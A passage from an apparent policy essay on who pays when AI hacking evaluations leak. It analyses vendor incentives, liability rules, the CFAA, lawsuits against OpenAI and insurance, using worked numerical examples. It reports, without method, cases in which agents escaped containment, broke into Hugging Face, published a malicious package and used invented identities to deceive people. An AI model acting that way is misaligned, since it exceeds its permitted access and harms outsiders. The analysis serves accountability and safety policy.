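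Some evaluators are nonprofits, which have no owners to keep the money saved by careless work. Yet AISI, which had no profit to make, also let models go out of bounds. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and named expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. These qualities make a tester's findings more believable, but they don't show whether its network is closed.

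There is no sign that careful vendors have left the market or that prices have collapsed, so Akerlof's full account is unproven here. Anderson and Moore's weaker claim fits better. They argue that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing for improving it. A vendor can stay in business under those conditions and still have little reason to buy a monitoring system.

### What better information cannot fix

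If labs could see everything, including how each vendor behaved on each run, they would stop paying the price of careful work when the work was careless. But they would still choose the containment that was best for themselves.

The invented example shows this once it includes outsiders and a third, stricter grade of service. The figures are in millions of dollars per contract and leave out the public benefit of testing.

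| Containment | Cost | Worth to the lab | Gain to lab and vendor | Outsiders' expected loss | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Careful | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Strict | 3.25 | 3.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When labs can't judge quality and there are too few careful vendors to keep the price up, only careless work sells. Full information moves the market to careful work, a large improvement that mostly benefits outsiders. Labs want some containment because a leak can halt their tests and embarrass them, and outsiders benefit as a by-product.

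Even a fully informed lab would turn down strict containment, which costs $250,000 more than careful containment but is worth only $150,000 more to the lab. Strict containment would also save outsiders $350,000, but they aren't the customer. In this example, labs get careless work instead of careful work because they can't see quality, and the externality would keep them from buying strict containment even if they could.

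The two failures are connected, because information also costs money. The lab and the vendor together gain $100,000 when work is careful rather than careless, so they won't spend more than that on inspections, logs or audits to ensure it, even though outsiders would gain $600,000. If an inspection costs $200,000, nobody buys it, and the lab remains ignorant for the same reason it would refuse to pay for strict containment. This may partly explain why four expert buyers failed to find an open connection, though they also underestimated the risk.

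Since July, labs have had a better idea of how much a leak can harm them, so they value containment more. In the example, they would buy the strict service if its value to them rose by a little over $100,000 and the value of the other two grades stayed the same. Publicity can cause such a rise for a time, and compulsory publication might make it last.

Akerlof's first remedy for hidden quality was the guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A vendor that promised to compensate a lab for any leak would have a reason to take care even on runs the lab never inspected. But the lab would negotiate that promise to cover its own losses, so a third party, such as the owner of a database that a model had emptied, would have no claim under it.

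## Liability for harm to outsiders

The owner of that database would need a claim that does not depend on a contract. Tort law, which lets people sue strangers who have harmed them, can provide one. A vendor that expects to pay for an outsider's loss has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

How much it spends depends on how often outsiders succeed. In the earlier example of a vendor choosing its containment budget, a failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $18 million. With no threat of lawsuits, the vendor spends $216,000, although $900,000 would be best for everyone. Now suppose that the vendor is liable for outsiders' losses, and let q be the chance that a harmed outsider detects the break-in, traces it to the vendor and recovers the full loss. A failure then costs the vendor, on average and in millions of dollars,

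2 + 18q

and its best spending on containment, also in millions, is

z = (√(10 + 90q) − 1)/10

If outsiders always recover damages, the vendor spends the full $900,000. If they recover in only half of cases (q = 0.5), it spends about $640,000. Its probability of failure is then 6.7%, compared with 15.8% without liability and 5% at the social optimum. Liability would therefore remove more than four-fifths of the excess risk even at this recovery rate, because a vendor buys the most effective precautions first.

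For leaking tests, q may be well below one half. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event prompted it to.

### Strict liability and negligence

The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the vendor pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a court sets the required level, called due care, at the socially optimal $900,000.

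A vendor that complies spends $900,000 and expects to lose another $100,000 from its own share of any failure, so complying costs it $1 million. A vendor that falls short is liable anyway, so its best choice is to spend only the amount the formula gives. Falling short costs more than complying once q exceeds about 0.23. Below that level, the vendor ignores the standard and behaves as it would under strict liability.

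| Chance that outsiders recover (q) | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $216,000 | $216,000 |
| 0.1 | $336,000 | $336,000 |
| 0.2 | $429,000 | $429,000 |
| 0.3 | $508,000 | $900,000 |
| 0.5 | $642,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Negligence does better in the middle of the range because a vendor that spends the extra amount needed to meet the standard escapes liability altogether. Under strict liability, that spending only makes a payout less likely.

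When q is low, a demanding standard can lead the vendor to spend less on security than a lower standard would. If q is 0.15 and due care is $900,000, the vendor does not comply and spends $385,000. If the court required only $600,000, the vendor would comply and spend that amount.

The table also uses the same q for both rules, which is doubtful. To win a negligence case, an outsider has to show which precautions the vendor left out, but the vendor and the lab hold the records. Under strict liability, the outsider only has to prove the harm and where it came from. If the extra burden of proof cut q under negligence from 0.5 to 0.2, the vendor would spend $429,000 under that rule and $642,000 under strict liability, reversing the ranking.

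The two rules also differ in how many tests they encourage. Even at the social optimum, outsiders' expected loss is $900,000. Under strict liability with certain recovery, the vendor bears this loss, so the programme costs it $1.9 million, compared with $1 million under negligence. A programme worth $1.5 million to the lab would therefore go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. Cancelling it is a mistake if the public would gain more than $400,000 from what the tests reveal.

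### When the vendor cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company with no money to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such a party is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. It takes less care because it ignores the part of the loss it could never pay.

Suppose the vendor in the example can pay at most $8 million in damages. Under strict liability, even if outsiders are certain to recover damages, a failure costs the vendor $10 million instead of $20 million, so it spends $607,000 on containment. Each failure also leaves outsiders with $10 million in uncompensated losses.

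Negligence works better than strict liability when the vendor has limited assets. The vendor still prefers to comply, because complying costs $1 million, less than it would expect to lose by falling short. If recovery were certain, the vendor would need only a little over $4 million in assets for the negligence standard to work, whereas strict liability needs $18 million to have its full effect. But limited assets and a low chance of recovery compound each other. A vendor that can pay $8 million complies only if the probability of recovery, q, is above about 0.51.

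*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from those who are never caught, which economists had long treated as the same problem. The distinction matters for the remedy. If half of the harmed outsiders recover damages, a court can restore the vendor's incentive by doubling the award, but doubling has no effect on a vendor that has already run out of money.

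*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. Shavell's analysis treats care as a non-monetary cost, but a vendor pays for containment out of the same funds that an outsider might later claim. If the containment budget in the example comes out of the $8 million, spending under strict liability rises only from $607,000 to about $611,000, and the vendor still complies with the negligence standard, so the ranking does not change.

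Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, so it could probably pay for the damage from a break-in at a small company. It might not be able to pay if a malicious package spread to thousands of businesses. A large company can protect its assets from damage claims by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with little money. A lab that hires a vendor with little money may unintentionally get similar protection, unless the law also holds the lab responsible.

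### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell had already compared lawsuits with safety rules in a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that liability has the advantage when the parties know more about a risk than a regulator does, and that it tends to cost less to administer because courts act only after somebody is harmed. He favored regulation on this comparison when the responsible party could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

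Evaluation vendors meet both conditions that favour regulation. An outsider may never notice a break-in, and a small vendor may not be able to pay for the damage from a large one.

The argument from knowledge is less clear. A lab knows more about its unreleased model than any regulator does, and a vendor knows more about its own network. But Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked an open connection, and AISI, a government body staffed by specialists, also misjudged internet access. A regulator would struggle to write good rules for monitoring a model that is supposed to attack, but it would need much less expertise to require a test of every outside connection before a run.

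Administrative cost matters less here than in most industries, because only a few organisations run these tests and an inspector could visit them all. The best system seems to combine a few simple rules for precautions that everyone understands with liability to cover the judgments that a regulator cannot make. Following the rules should not excuse a vendor that knew of another danger and ignored it.

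### Unauthorised access under federal law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), predates modern AI. No court has decided how to judge intent under it when a model breaks into a computer that no human told it to attack. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that companies testing models with reduced safeguards could still face prosecution and civil claims.

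The lawyers' argument relies on a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Another provision lets people who suffer damage or loss from a violation sue. The lawyers think a claimant could call it reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards, tell it to exploit software flaws and leave it any route to the internet.

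Recklessness is enough only for the damage, however. The access itself must still be intentional, and a vendor that sends a model after a fictional company does not obviously intend to enter a real one. Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that might help a claimant:

- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.
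- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia accepted that drivers had adequately alleged intent when a remote software update caused damage that the carmaker had not intended.

However, both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines. Morris released his program on a live network, and Porsche sent its update to customers' cars. Irregular and Anthropic, by contrast, thought their models could not reach anyone else's machines.

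The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports a more recent ruling that concerned AI agents directly. On 5 August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the decision leaves open what happens when a model accesses a system that nobody told it to access.

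OpenAI would find it harder than Irregular to deny recklessness, because OpenAI knew about the one connection it had left in place. It could respond that it had isolated everything else and that even the software's maker did not know about the flaw. A vendor that never checked for a connection could argue that it knew of no risk that it could have disregarded, so a standard based on known risks can discourage vendors from checking.

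Cohen and colleagues instead recommend that companies record each decision to lower a safeguard, along with the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A documented analysis can be a good defence, although it would be a poor one if the company identified a serious risk in it and then ran the test unchanged.

Executive Order 14409 makes prosecution more likely by directing the Attorney General, in Section 4, to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Prosecutors still have to prove everything the CFAA requires. A later president could change these priorities without Congress, so a vendor planning several years ahead may give the order little weight.

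### Negligence when the safeguards are off

Ordinary negligence looks like a more promising claim for most outsiders because it requires no proof of intent. Experts told the Independent Tribune that claimants would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

A claimant would struggle to show that switching off a model's classifiers is careless in itself, because capability tests often require it. A stronger argument is that a company that deliberately removes one layer of protection must make sure the next one works. Anthropic has come close to accepting this by writing that such tests are safe only with appropriate containment. But no court has decided what due care requires of a lab or vendor in these circumstances.

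A defendant might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, but that defence gets weaker with each disclosed incident. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents caused by AI agents as a foreseeable risk, and that companies using advanced agents will face wider expectations of reasonable protection. Outsiders harmed by the first break-ins may therefore have weaker claims than those harmed by identical ones a year later.

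Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The wording seems broad enough to cover both a lab that built a model and a vendor that ran it, though no court has ruled on this in a case involving a containment failure.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability, so an outsider still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The Independent Tribune notes that a defendant can argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility. A lab could therefore blame its vendor's network, and the vendor could blame the lab's prompt. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

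Contract law offers a narrower route. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that the most immediate legal claim in the AISI case may be breach of GitHub's terms of service. That claim would help GitHub more than the volunteer who had to deal with the malicious code, since the volunteer had no agreement with AISI. The firm identifies the agent's use of invented identities to deceive people as a separate legal issue.

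### The lawsuits so far

Two cases over the Hugging Face break-in could answer some of these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

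LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. It also makes an economic argument, accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and does not ask for damages. It was not a victim of the break-in, so it has to show some injury of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. If the court decides this is not enough, the case could end without a ruling on who is liable for an AI agent's actions.

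California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not have that difficulty in his lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He argues in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta calls the attack foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

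The complaint describes a much larger problem than one break-in. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. The state says that in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

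California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. But the court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, give up gains from unlawful conduct and change its practices, which could cost far more.

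These cases also show why q may be low even when an outsider has detected an attack and knows its source. Hugging Face detected the break-in, and OpenAI then identified its own models as the cause. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune. In Bot Mutiny's account, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says there are "structural reasons" for that but doesn't specify them. A company that hosts AI models may value a good relationship with a leading lab more than a payout. OpenAI's cooperation may also have been enough for Hugging Face.

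Evidence is also hard to get. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI sent back mostly public information and redacted documents. A small business could also demand records once it had filed a lawsuit, but it would first have to know whom to sue and have the money to do so.

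Florida's broader case against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, includes claims of negligence and strict liability. It concerns harm to the public from ChatGPT rather than leaking tests (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), but a ruling on strict liability could influence later cases about containment.

By early December 2026, news reports had mentioned no ruling in the LASST or California cases and no lawsuit against Irregular. It is unknown whether any outsider has received a private settlement. Both lawsuits over Hugging Face concern a test that OpenAI ran itself, so they will not directly determine how a lab and a vendor should share liability.

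### The lab or the vendor

The Independent Tribune's experts think the company that created the agent is the most obvious defendant, but that claimants might also sue whoever deployed it. The defendants could then bring claims against each other, just as a shop that sells a faulty product can claim against the manufacturer.

Under joint and several liability, an outsider can collect the full award from either the lab or the vendor, and whichever company pays can then seek the other's share. This helps outsiders, who cannot tell whether the lab's instructions or the vendor's network did more to cause the break-in. They can also collect from the lab when the vendor has run out of money.

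The contract can then move the cost between the two companies through an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. The vendor loses its reason to protect outsiders if the lab indemnifies it, but keeps that reason, at least up to the amount it can pay, if it indemnifies the lab.

The example shows the effect on containment. The table assumes strict liability, certain recovery and a vendor that can pay at most $8 million.

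| Arrangement | Vendor's spending | Probability of failure | Outsiders' unpaid loss per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor is liable | $607,000 | 7.1% | $10 million |
| The lab pays for everything and does not check the vendor | $216,000 | 15.8% | None |
| Both are liable, and the vendor indemnifies the lab as far as it can | $607,000 | 7.1% | None |
| The same, and the lab also sets and verifies the vendor's containment | $900,000 | 5.0% | None |

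The last arrangement pays for itself if verifying the work costs less than about $121,000. When the vendor indemnifies the lab for the first $8 million of each failure, the lab still bears $10 million. Raising containment spending from $607,000 to $900,000 saves the lab about $207,000 in expected damages and leaves the vendor about $86,000 worse off, so the lab can compensate the vendor and have about $121,000 left to cover verification.

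Making the lab liable also helps when the quality of an assurance provider's security is hard to observe, because a lab that expects to pay damages if an outsider's database is wiped will want to see the provider's isolation logs.

The lab's control over testing is another reason to hold it liable. The lab decides which model to supply and whether to remove the classifiers, and it can refuse to let a test start. The vendor usually has closer control of the network, so it should keep a meaningful share of the liability. But if the vendor bore all of it, outsiders would be left with large losses, and labs would benefit from choosing vendors too poor to be worth suing.

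The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread to the company's own. Such a clause would help a company that has one of these agreements, but an outsider without one would still depend on a legal duty to report or on the goodwill of whoever found the break-in.

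### Small evaluators and safe harbours

The main worry about liability is that it will drive out the evaluators that the public most needs. A large company can survive a lawsuit that would close a nonprofit, and legal fees can harm a nonprofit even if it wins. With fewer evaluators, labs would face fewer independent checks and have even less choice of vendor.

In the example, the vendor's expected cost without liability is $530,000. Strict liability with certain recovery raises it by about $1.37 million, to $1.9 million, and the vendor would need that much more from its clients. Negligence raises it by only $470,000. A clear negligence standard therefore burdens small evaluators less than strict liability does, as long as they can work out in advance what it requires and prove afterwards that they complied.

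Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring parties to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance may improve their decisions about whether to take part in a dangerous activity and how carefully to do it, but may also keep out some parties with few assets whose work is worthwhile. Among assurance vendors, these requirements could keep out a nonprofit whose tests benefit the public, because it cannot charge the public for them.

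Evaluators that cannot run dangerous tests safely should leave the market for those tests. They could still interview staff, review a lab's evidence or run tests in an environment that a better-funded organisation maintains. When a small evaluator's hacking tests are worth their full cost, a lab or a government can pay to contain them. Excusing the evaluator from liability would instead shift the cost to outsiders.

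Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a different kind of protection in their 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They worried that researchers who probe AI products in good faith could face lawsuits from the companies or lose their accounts. They asked labs to promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their access for such work, provided the researchers followed agreed rules on disclosing flaws.

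The proposed safe harbour addresses a conflict between an evaluator and a lab. A lab can waive its own right to sue, but not the rights of an outsider whose server a model has attacked, so the safe harbour would not protect an evaluator from an outsider's claim. It also was not designed for vendors like Irregular, which already have the lab's permission to test.

A legislature could extend the protection to harm done to outsiders, but a blanket exemption would set q to zero and return the vendor in the example to spending $216,000. A conditional exemption would do less damage. An evaluator might avoid liability if it had verified its isolation before the run, monitored the model and promptly told anyone affected. This would amount to a negligence rule with the required precautions specified in advance, which would help a small nonprofit. Someone would still need to cover outsiders' losses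 that occur despite those precautions, and the lab is the obvious candidate.

### Extra damages for near misses

Ordinary damages are based on the harm that happened, so they can be far too low when a containment failure does little damage by luck, as when a malicious package reached only 15 systems because the registry removed it quickly. They also cannot deter a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

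In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil suggested letting courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm through a failure that could have led to a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so the company would pay in advance, through the small cases, for a catastrophe it could never pay for afterward.

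Suppose one containment failure in a thousand causes $10 billion of harm and the other 999 cause little. Adding about $10 million to the damages in each ordinary case would make companies pay, on average, for the catastrophic one. This calculation depends on the odds, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a containment failure would end in disaster. Lawyers on each side could easily defend figures that differ by a factor of a hundred.

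American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil argues that his proposal would work only if courts could award them without malice or recklessness, which would be a considerable change in the law. Otherwise, a vendor that honestly believed its network was closed might never face them.

The proposal also works only if a claimant has suffered some harm. AISI found no real-world damage from its July incident, so a case like that might never reach the stage where a court could add to the damages. In the example, a vendor that can pay only $8 million already faces $18 million in ordinary damages. Another $10 million would not change its behaviour, though it could change the behaviour of a lab that shared the liability.

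## Insurance and the pricing of containment risk

A vendor with only $8 million can still cover $18 million of damage if it has bought liability insurance. The insurer charges a premium in advance and pays the outsider after a failure. If careful vendors pay lower premiums, each vendor also has a reason to spend on containment before a failure.

Liability insurance can make up for a vendor's lack of money but not for outsiders' failure to recover damages, because it pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If outsiders never notice break-ins or cannot win in court, the insurer expects no claims, so the fair premium is zero and the vendor in the running example still spends $216,000 on security. If outsiders recover in one case in five, even a perfectly designed premium raises that spending only to $429,000, the same as under strict liability without insurance.

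An outsider's insurer may help with the second problem. A company with a cyber policy can claim on it after a break-in, and its insurer can then usually sue whoever caused the loss. Insurers employ investigators and lawyers, and they have less reason than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with a lab. But a volunteer who maintains a software project is unlikely to have such a policy.

### How the premium changes the vendor's budget

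Suppose that outsiders always recover their losses and that the vendor's policy covers all $18 million. The vendor still bears its own $2 million. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the fair premium in millions of dollars is

18 × 0.5/(10z + 1)

where z is spending on containment. An insurer that can observe z can charge exactly this amount. Each extra dollar of containment then lowers the premium by as much as it lowers outsiders' expected loss, so the vendor spends the socially optimal $900,000.

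An insurer that cannot observe z has to charge a flat premium based on how it expects vendors to behave. Because more containment does not lower the premium, the vendor considers only its own $2 million loss and spends $216,000 on containment, as it would with no liability. The insurer anticipates this and charges a premium of $2.85 million.

A deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. With a $4 million deductible, a failure costs the vendor $6 million, and the vendor spends about $450,000 on security.

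| Arrangement | Spending on containment | Probability of failure | Premium | Vendor's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, vendor can pay in full | $900,000 | 5.0% | None | $1.90 million |
| Full cover, premium follows care | $900,000 | 5.0% | $0.90 million | $1.90 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | $216,000 | 15.8% | $2.85 million | $3.38 million |
| Flat premium, $4 million deductible | $448,000 | 9.1% | $1.28 million | $2.27 million |

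The vendor bears the cost when the insurer cannot observe its containment. If fully insured, the vendor would gain up to $1.48 million by letting the insurer observe it, so a careful vendor should be willing to share its isolation logs.

Partial observation of a vendor's precautions helps in proportion to how much the insurer can observe. If discounts reflect only a tenth of the claims that a precaution prevents, the vendor spends $336,000. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a specific precaution, such as testing every outside connection before a run. This gives the vendor a strong incentive, but if the vendor breaks the condition and the insurer refuses to pay, the outsider may get nothing. A better clause would have the insurer pay the outsider first and then recover what it can from the vendor.

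A clean claims record is a poor substitute for inspection. A vendor that spends $900,000 on each programme has a 77% chance of completing five in a row without a failure, while one that spends $216,000 has a 42% chance. An insurer that sees five clean programmes therefore cannot tell with much confidence which kind of vendor it is insuring.

### What cyber insurers have managed to observe

Ordinary cyber insurance has had more than two decades to deal with this problem. Rainer Böhme and Galina Schwartz surveyed the theoretical models in 2010. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Modeling Cyber-Insurance* summarises their framework, which covers three difficulties: one firm's security depends on another's, firms' losses are correlated, and insurers know less than their customers. Böhme and Schwartz found much more optimism about cyber insurance as a way to improve security in informal arguments than in the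 formal models, whose results cast doubt on whether the market could work at all.

*Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) examines the hope that insurers will gather information about attacks and guide their customers' security spending. In its model, insurers are unlikely to coordinate security in this way and may even reduce firms' total security spending. In other models, insurance can push firms past a tipping point into protecting themselves. The results depend heavily on what insurers are assumed to observe.

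Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied how insurers price risk in practice and whether they could tell risky clients from safe ones. They also warned that insurance could backfire through moral hazard. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes their finding that many policies used a flat rate. Others adjusted the price for a firm's revenue or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also used answers to security questionnaires. If a premium varies only with revenue, a customer cannot lower it by taking more care, just as with a flat rate.

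In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore examined how insurers assess security, what procedures they require and how they help after incidents. They concluded that cyber insurance is "a weak form of governance at present", a conclusion Schneier reprints in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*. Insurers looked at organisational procedures more than technical controls, rarely required basic security measures in contracts and offered discounts too small to matter much. They did pay for outside experts to respond to incidents, which suggests that they thought cleaning up worked better than prevention.

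Competition between insurers made this worse. According to Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, applicants and brokers spent the first two decades of cyber insurance seeking out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, so insurers that understood security could not use what they knew. Heavy losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, ended that period. Insurers began to insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication and secure backups.

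Claims on standalone cyber policies in the United States then fell from roughly two-thirds of premiums in 2020 and 2021 to under half in 2022. The new requirements may have helped, but insurers had also raised their prices steeply, which lowers that ratio even if customers suffer as many attacks. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a think tank's submission to the US Treasury, describes a market of over $14 billion in premiums whose underwriting still falls short of what policymakers expected.

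Controls that work against ransomware may also be the wrong ones for AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Still, an insurer cannot tell from a questionnaire about staff passwords and backups whether a test network is closed.

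### Exclusions and specialist insurers

For several years, companies had what lawyers call "silent" AI cover, because their ordinary policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. But in January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest of these removes cover for injury and damage under a company's general liability policy.

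Generative AI exclusions are broadly worded. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a form for product liability, excludes coverage for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any learning model trained on data and able to create content or responses, including code. A second form from the same office uses this definition to exclude personal and advertising injury. A model that writes and publishes a malicious software package easily fits the definition.

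An evaluation vendor may lose less cover from these forms than it seems, because standard general liability policies do not count electronic data as property and would have paid little for a wiped database anyway. The vendor relies more on its cyber policy and on professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance. Jones Day (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that removes professional liability cover for any loss attributable to the use of AI. This would leave a vendor whose whole business is running AI models with hardly any cover.

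It is not yet clear how many insurers will use their AI exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026 and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. In July, an expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy but said insurers were still weighing their options.

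Specialist insurers are starting to cover AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertised the broadest cover, for 44 of the 55 threats. It offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. If the audit tests containment, this arrangement resembles a premium that varies with the policyholder's precautions. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, advertised cover for 30 threats. Leung and colleagues relied on public statements, so they treat their counts as an upper limit on what the policies would actually cover.

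Coverage limits are modest. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives a range of $2 million to $50 million across specialist policies, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for smaller firms that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as covering situations that standard policies miss.

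### Would a policy pay for a leaking test?

No insurer appears to advertise cover for harm that a model does to outsiders during an evaluation. A vendor could have negotiated such cover privately, and nobody outside the companies knows whether Irregular or its clients had it. Without a policy that expressly covers this harm, the vendor would have to argue that a policy written for something else covers a containment failure.

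AI liability policies are a poor fit for containment risk. Armilla's launch announcement describes a policy that covers cases where an AI application fails to perform as intended or makes critical errors. A model that breaks into a database during a hacking test has, in one sense, performed well, and the fault lies in the network around it. Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer also sell a combined product in which Chaucer pays for losses driven by a breach and Armilla pays for losses driven by AI. Losses from a test that escapes containment arguably fall under both categories, but the two firms have agreed in advance on rules for dividing losses.

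Rosanes observes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that insurers did not write standard cyber policies with an event like the Hugging Face breach in mind. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) asks whether an autonomous system's act qualifies as a cyber incident. Many cyber policies cover a company whose network passes malicious code to someone else, which is probably the closest existing match for the package that Mythos 5 published. The insurer could argue that the vendor ordered the attack and that the policy excludes intentional acts. The vendor would answer that it meant to attack only a fictional company.

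Insurers responded to the summer's incidents mainly by clarifying their policy wording. A late-August Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. QBE said its cyber policies would still cover an AI-related event that led to a conventional cyber incident. In September, Beazley issued what *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (Insurance Age, 2026) calls a "clarifying endorsement". Some executives told Reuters that exclusions were under discussion for cases where an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, which could easily describe a model in a hacking test.

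*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists the loss scenarios in a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. These scenarios are aimed at the thousands of businesses that use AI, not at evaluators. Very few organisations run dangerous tests, so an insurer may not think it worth designing a policy for them.

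### Rare, shared and extreme losses

That small market also leaves insurers with very little data. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three standard tests of insurability: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out. CSIS considers the third failure the most serious, because insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. An insurer covering evaluations could learn more fairly cheaply by requiring logs from each run, even if it could not put a precise value on each precaution.

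Losses are harder to insure when they happen together. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* separates risks that are independent between policyholders, which insurers can pool, from risks that affect many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers four labs, each with a 5% chance per year of an $18 million claim. Claims average $3.6 million a year whether the labs use separate vendors or share one. If the labs use separate vendors that fail independently, $36 million is enough to pay all claims in 99 years out of 100. If they share one vendor whose failure affects them all, the insurer needs $72 million to meet the same standard. Holding the extra money is expensive, so the premium rises even though average claims do not.

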